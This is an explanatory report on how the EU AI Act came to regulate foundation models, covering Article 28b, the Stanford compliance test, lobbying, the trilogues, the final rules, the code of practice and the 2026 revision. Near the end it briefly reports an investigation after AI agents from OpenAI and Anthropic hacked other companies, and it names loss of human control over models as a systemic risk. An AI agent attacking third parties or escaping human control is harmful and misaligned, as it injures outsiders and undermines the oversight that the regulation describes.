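If a customer of a foundation model's maker plans to build a hiring tool, the customer will be the provider of a high-risk system and must meet the full requirements for one. The maker must therefore supply documentation detailed enough for the customer to comply. Before release, the maker also needs a quality management system, an entry in the EU database, a notice telling chatbot users that they are talking to a machine, safeguards against illegal content and a published copyright summary. It does not need a regulator's approval.

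OpenAI would have had to disclose more about its models to meet these duties. *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) quotes the company's report on GPT-4, which withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and dataset construction on grounds of competition and safety. Providers would have had to enter several of these facts in the EU database. The law firm Fieldfisher, in *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, thought that models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM 2 would probably have had to leave the market immediately if the draft had already been in force. Companies would in fact have had a transition period, and much of what was missing was paperwork they could have produced in that time.

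### Whether to regulate the model or its uses

Voss and large developers such as Google and Microsoft wanted to keep the Act's original approach, which ties risk to how a system is used. The Center for Data Innovation gave the example of invented text, which is fine in a novel but not in a scientific journal. The model's maker can't know which one a user is writing, and rules that treat both alike make the harmless use more expensive.

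The co-rapporteurs thought the firm in control of the model should bear part of the responsibility. The preamble to their text mentions downstream firms' "lack of control" over a model's development and the imbalance of power between them and its maker. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, similarly argued in *Protect the EU AI Act* that a flaw in a foundation model spreads to every product built on it, and that the firms making those products know less about the model than its developer does. The institute also rejected codes of conduct as a substitute for law because companies can follow them selectively.

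The two sides disagreed mainly about which risks a developer can deal with in the model itself. Some risks are clearly best handled there, because only the developer knows what it copied to train the model, and a small firm that rents access can't repair a security flaw or remove a bias the model learned from its data. Other risks depend on where the model is used, so the committees made deployers assess the effect on people's rights.

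Responsibility for disinformation and fraud is harder to assign, because a persuasive letter may be legal until someone sends it under a false name. A developer can make its model refuse obvious requests and block customers who misuse the model, but the developer will miss many cases and loses most of this control once people can download and alter the model.

Article 28b fits this division fairly well because it added duties for the model without removing those for high-risk uses. The preamble states that the added duties did not make foundation models high-risk. Regulating only uses would have made firms responsible for copyright and security problems they could not solve. The critics had a stronger case against the broadest duty, which was to reduce foreseeable risks to democracy and the rule of law, because no accepted test could show that a general-purpose model had met it.

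Open and small developers had their own objections. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, complained in *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act* that the definition would catch narrow models, such as those for weather analysis or content moderation. The preamble partly addresses this by excluding models that developers can't adapt to a wide range of tasks. But a small laboratory with a general model would still have had the same duties as Google. Some of these duties are also awkward for open releases. For example, a developer can't keep a model secure "throughout its lifecycle" when thousands of people run their own copies. The argument against exempting open models is that a downloadable model can be as capable as a closed one, and its developer can't recall it if something goes wrong.

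In *Adapting the EU AI Act to deal with generative AI*, published in World Commerce Review, the Brussels think tank Bruegel proposed a compromise that would have reserved the full duties for the largest, "systemic" models. Their developers can better afford to comply, and a mistake by a firm with few customers usually does less damage. The final law also has stricter rules for the most powerful models.

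Others thought the text required too little of providers. Bommasani and colleagues wanted providers, perhaps only the most influential ones, to disclose how people use their models, for example for medical advice or legal documents. They also recommended stronger duties on deployment. The committees had instead weakened these duties by dropping the checks on business customers and the reporting of incidents.

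### The Stanford test

Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models tested how far companies already met the draft. They published the results on 15 June 2023, the day after the plenary vote. They found 22 requirements for foundation models in the Parliament's text and chose the 12 they could assess from public information. Three of these concerned data, two concerned computing resources, four concerned the model itself and three concerned its deployment.

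The researchers wrote a scale from 0 to 4 for each requirement and applied it to the main models of ten providers, for a maximum total of 48. Two of them scored every model independently, and the whole team then settled the differences. The two sets of scores agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74. This measure corrects for chance and equals 1 when two people always agree.

BLOOM, an open model from Hugging Face and the BigScience project, came first with 36 points. Tech Brew (2023) reported that PaLM 2 got 27, GPT-4 25 and Meta's LLaMA 21. According to Techzine's *Research*, three models scored below 10: Anthropic's Claude, Jurassic-2 from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, and Luminous from Germany's Aleph Alpha. Most providers did badly on copyright, energy use, risk mitigation and evaluation. None of the ten providers explained why it could not reduce its remaining risks.

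Open and closed developers lost points on different requirements. EleutherAI, a group that publishes its models openly, got 19 of 20 points for disclosing its data and computing resources. Google got 11 of 12 on deployment, where a company that controls access to its model has an advantage. A provider that matched the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on every requirement would have received 42 points. The researchers concluded that providers could feasibly comply.

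The scores measure disclosure more than safety. A company that tested its model thoroughly but published nothing could get a low score, even though the draft would have let it show some of its documentation only to the authorities. Kevin Klyman, one of the two lead authors, said in Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023) that because of this secrecy "we cannot tell just how risky some foundation models are".

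The finding that compliance was feasible also does not cover all 22 requirements. The researchers had to leave out several of the most demanding ones, partly because no accepted standards existed for judging them, and they acknowledged that their scores therefore understate the difficulty of full compliance. Better documentation would have raised many of the scores without making a large language model predictable or corrigible.

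## Lobbying, and what the negotiations with governments changed

Technology companies lobbied heavily while the committees drafted their text. Campaign groups concluded that this pressure weakened the rules for general-purpose AI, but the companies lost some of the arguments they cared about most.

### What the meeting records show

The most detailed count of the lobbying is in *Byte by byte*, a November 2023 report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels. The group used data from Parltrack, a project that collects the Parliament's public records, and counted declared meetings whose title or subject mentioned AI. By 12 October, members had declared 277 such meetings for 2023, 225 of them before the plenary vote in June. Companies and trade associations accounted for 185 of the 277, or two-thirds, up from 56% between 2019 and 2022. About one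 meeting in ten was with civil society.

March was the busiest month, with 67 meetings. The co-rapporteurs also proposed separate duties for general-purpose AI that month. The American Chamber of Commerce, which represents US companies, had seven meetings in March, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each.

The real number of meetings was probably higher than these figures, because until November 2023 only members with an official role on a bill had to declare their meetings with lobbyists. The search would also have missed a meeting labelled "digital policy", and it may have included talks about AI that had nothing to do with the Act. The records also contain little about what people discussed, and members, unlike the Commission, don't have to release notes of their meetings under freedom of information rules. The count is therefore good evidence of who had access to members, but not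 of what they achieved with it.

### What the companies asked for

OpenAI's early requests are known because Time magazine obtained Commission documents. In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, the company sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the model it was then selling, was not a high-risk system by itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. The company also asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have classified systems as high-risk if their text or images could pass for human work.

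Some of OpenAI's other points were reasonable. The company wanted to be able to fix safety problems quickly without first going through a long official assessment. It also thought that drafting a job advertisement, or exam questions for a teacher to check, should not count as high-risk just because the work concerned employment or education. OpenAI told Time that it had written the paper at the request of EU policymakers.

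Google, Microsoft and Meta sent papers to the governments during the trilogues, and Corporate Europe Observatory obtained them through freedom of information requests in Sweden. Microsoft wanted to remove the references to independent experts from the Parliament's text. All three companies opposed the copyright summary, which Google called "unnecessary and difficult to implement", and objected to the rules on environmental impact. Meta's submission was 134 pages long and set out its own wording for dozens of articles beside the three institutions' versions.

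Two public interventions came too late to affect the committee vote. In late May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to follow the new rules but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. After the plenary vote in June, about 150 European companies signed an open letter warning that the rules for foundation models would bring disproportionate costs and legal risks, and would leave Europe less productive than the United States. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was advising Mistral AI, a French start-up building its own models, helped organise the letter.

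Civil society groups lobbied for stricter rules. Sarah Chander of EDRi complained that the duties the Parliament proposed for foundation models were much narrower than those it had earlier planned for general-purpose AI. During the trilogues, more than a hundred organisations called for the high-risk filter to be removed. The Parliament's legal service also criticised the revised filter because it gave producers wide discretion in classifying their own systems, but the negotiators kept the filter.

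### Whether lobbying weakened the text

| Companies' request | Earliest document | Text of 11 May 2023 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| No high-risk label by default | September 2022 | Granted | Granted |
| Rules for uses, none for models | 2022 | Refused | Refused |
| No compulsory independent experts | September 2023 | Granted | Granted, but the Commission can appoint its own |
| No copyright summary | Trilogues, 2023 | Refused | Refused, and the summary covers all training content |
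| No energy reporting | Trilogues, 2023 | Refused | Partly granted: authorities can ask for an estimate |
| Duties only for the most capable models | September 2023 | Refused | Partly granted: they have the strictest duties |

The high-risk label is the companies' clearest success. OpenAI had asked for its removal in a white paper, and the committees' text did not contain it. "They got what they asked for," Chander told Time after reading the paper. But OpenAI had sent it to the Commission and the Council, neither of which wrote the Parliament's text. The company did meet members of the Parliament in 2023. Kim Van Sparrentak, the Greens' negotiator, recalled that it demonstrated ChatGPT to her and asked for "flexibility".

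Opposition within the EPP could also explain the change. Axel Voss objected publicly to the label, and the co-rapporteurs wanted the support of his group. The label also had a flaw, since it would have covered harmless writing tools. The co-rapporteurs might therefore have dropped it without any pressure from companies. However, the evidence on the EPP consists mostly of Voss's own statements, and lobbyists may have helped persuade him or his colleagues.

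The case that lobbying changed the text is weaker for the provision on independent experts. The draft of 14 April required their involvement and the May text made it optional, which suited the companies. But the stricter draft came after the busiest month of lobbying, and the earliest known paper opposing their involvement dates from September. The committees said they made the change because few people were qualified to do the work.

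Corporate Europe Observatory attributed more influence to lobbying than this evidence supports. In February 2023, the group reported in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* that lobbying had led both the Parliament and the Council to postpone rules on general-purpose AI, but the co-rapporteurs proposed such rules a few weeks later. In November, it wrote that large technology companies had "largely succeeded" in preventing necessary requirements for foundation models, but the December deal made several of those requirements binding.

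The number of meetings is also a poor guide to results. Civil society groups had far fewer meetings than industry, yet the committees adopted the full ban on live face recognition that many of them had demanded. Technology companies had less reason to fight that ban, because it mainly affected the police. They lobbied hard on the copyright summary, which directly affected their interests, but lost.

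### The trilogues and the revolt of three governments

The plenary adopted the Parliament's position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament. At the first trilogue that evening, each side only set out its priorities. On 18 July the negotiators agreed on most of the measures to support innovation. They met on 2 and 3 October but did not settle the high-risk rules, according to a note from the Council of the European Union. They met again on 24 October and planned a final round for 6 December.

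At the early October meeting, the Commission suggested two levels of duties for foundation models, with possible outside audits for the stricter level (Open Future, *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models*, 2023). Spain, which was chairing the Council, then proposed basic transparency for all foundation models and additional requirements for "very capable" ones. Microsoft seems to have known of this plan before the press did. In a position paper of 13 October, four days before the first public reports of the Spanish proposal, it asked for rules covering only the most capable models.

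After the meeting on 24 October, an agreement seemed close. The Parliament had given up its plan to put the same duties on every foundation model, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk?*. But in November, France, Germany and Italry rejected the tiered approach. They wanted the law to regulate how companies use AI, and developers of foundation models to follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. The Parliament's negotiators walked out of one meeting. Another, on 27 November, ended without progress, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

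France and Germany each had a company to protect. Mistral had raised €105 million four weeks after its founding, and Germany's Aleph Alpha had recently raised $500 million. Cédric O argued that the Parliament's rules would in practice prevent European companies from building large language models. His argument had some force against Article 28b, which gave a new company the same duties as Google, but less against the tiers, whose strictest duties would at first have applied mainly to American companies. The governments may have been thinking of the models that Mistral and Aleph Alpha hoped to build later.

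Spain offered a compromise on 28 November. Its draft, circulated by the Council of the European Union, contained obligations described in the note as "very limited" and let developers comply through codes of practice. A model would have been presumed to have the most advanced capabilities if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Spain also asked governments whether they could accept adding the measurement of energy use to the codes.

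The final trilogue, from 6 to 8 December, produced a deal. The governments endorsed the text unanimously on 2 February 2024. The two committees approved it on 13 February by 71 to 8, with 7 abstentions, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Timeline of Developments*. The plenary passed it on 13 March by 523 to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council adopted the Act on 21 May.

### The final rules for general-purpose AI models

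The Act calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models" and gives them their own chapter. All providers must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must also write technical documentation and give the necessary information to companies that build on their models. Providers of open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties, unless their models are among the most powerful.

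The Act has stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

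The threshold is a tenth of the one in Spain's draft. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the best-known model of the time, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the final threshold but below the draft's. Computing power is easy to measure before a model's release, but it is only a rough sign of what the model can do, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of training. The Commission can therefore change the threshold or apply the rules to a model below it. A provider can also argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk.

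| Subject | Article 28b, 2023 | Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing risks | All models | Models with systemic risk |
| Training data | Checks for suitability and bias | Description in the documentation |
| Published summary | Copyrighted training data of generative models | All training content |
| Energy | Efficiency standards and logging | Known or estimated use in the documentation |
| Serious incidents | No duty | Reporting for models with systemic risk |
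| Open source | Same duties | Partial exemption |
| Maximum fine | €10 million or 2% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

The Parliament secured binding rules for models, but most developers have lighter duties than it wanted. The final law dropped the requirements for interpretability and corrigibility. It is stricter than Article 28b in some respects for the largest developers, who have to report incidents and can face higher fines. The Parliament also wanted an independent AI Office, but the Office that supervises these models is part of the Commission.

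### The code of practice and the first enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Independent experts had drafted a code of practice on how providers could meet them, and the Commission published it that July. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers. The chapter on safety and security is only for those whose models pose systemic risk, and it lists four risks they must examine: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model.

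Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show by other means that they do. France, Germany and Italy had wanted a code in place of binding duties, so they got only part of what they asked for. The code also revived the idea of independent experts by requiring signatories to have outsiders evaluate their most powerful models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find qualified evaluators.

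The code gives companies less legal protection than an official technical standard would. According to the European Parliament's research service, a company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the Act, but following the code creates no such presumption. By October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models.

For the first year, the Commission could not fine providers of these models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is a small team to examine models from some of the world's richest companies, although the Commission can also hire outside experts.

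The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office expected providers to have their documentation ready and asked additional questions of those whose models pose systemic risk. In October, Euronews reported that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other companies. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies in such cases, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

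### The revision of 2026

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules as part of a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

The same two committees, with different members since the 2024 election, backed a revision of the Act on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted in European Parliament*. Negotiators reached a deal with the governments on 7 May, and the committees approved it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions.

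The plenary gave the revision its final approval on 16 June by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The EPP, the Socialists, Renew and most Greens voted in favour, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Most members of The Left voted against, and most conservatives and members further to the right abstained. The Council adopted the revision on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. It became law on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

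| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original bans in Article 5 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency rules; Commission enforcement of the rules for models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on nudification tools; marking of AI-generated content by systems sold before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems listed in Annex III |
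| 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems in regulated products |

The revision also extended the AI Office's supervision to some AI systems that model providers build themselves and to AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It loosened other requirements. For example, White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that software that only assists users or improves a product's performance no longer automatically counts as a safety component if its failure would not endanger anyone.

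Companies had a fair argument for the delay, since they could not follow standards that did not exist. Only one of the standards had appeared by October 2026. But the postponement also affects people who need the law's protection. The chapter on high-risk systems contains the rights assessments that the committees wanted from deployers and the requirement that police get approval to search recordings using facial recognition. Neither will apply before December 2027.
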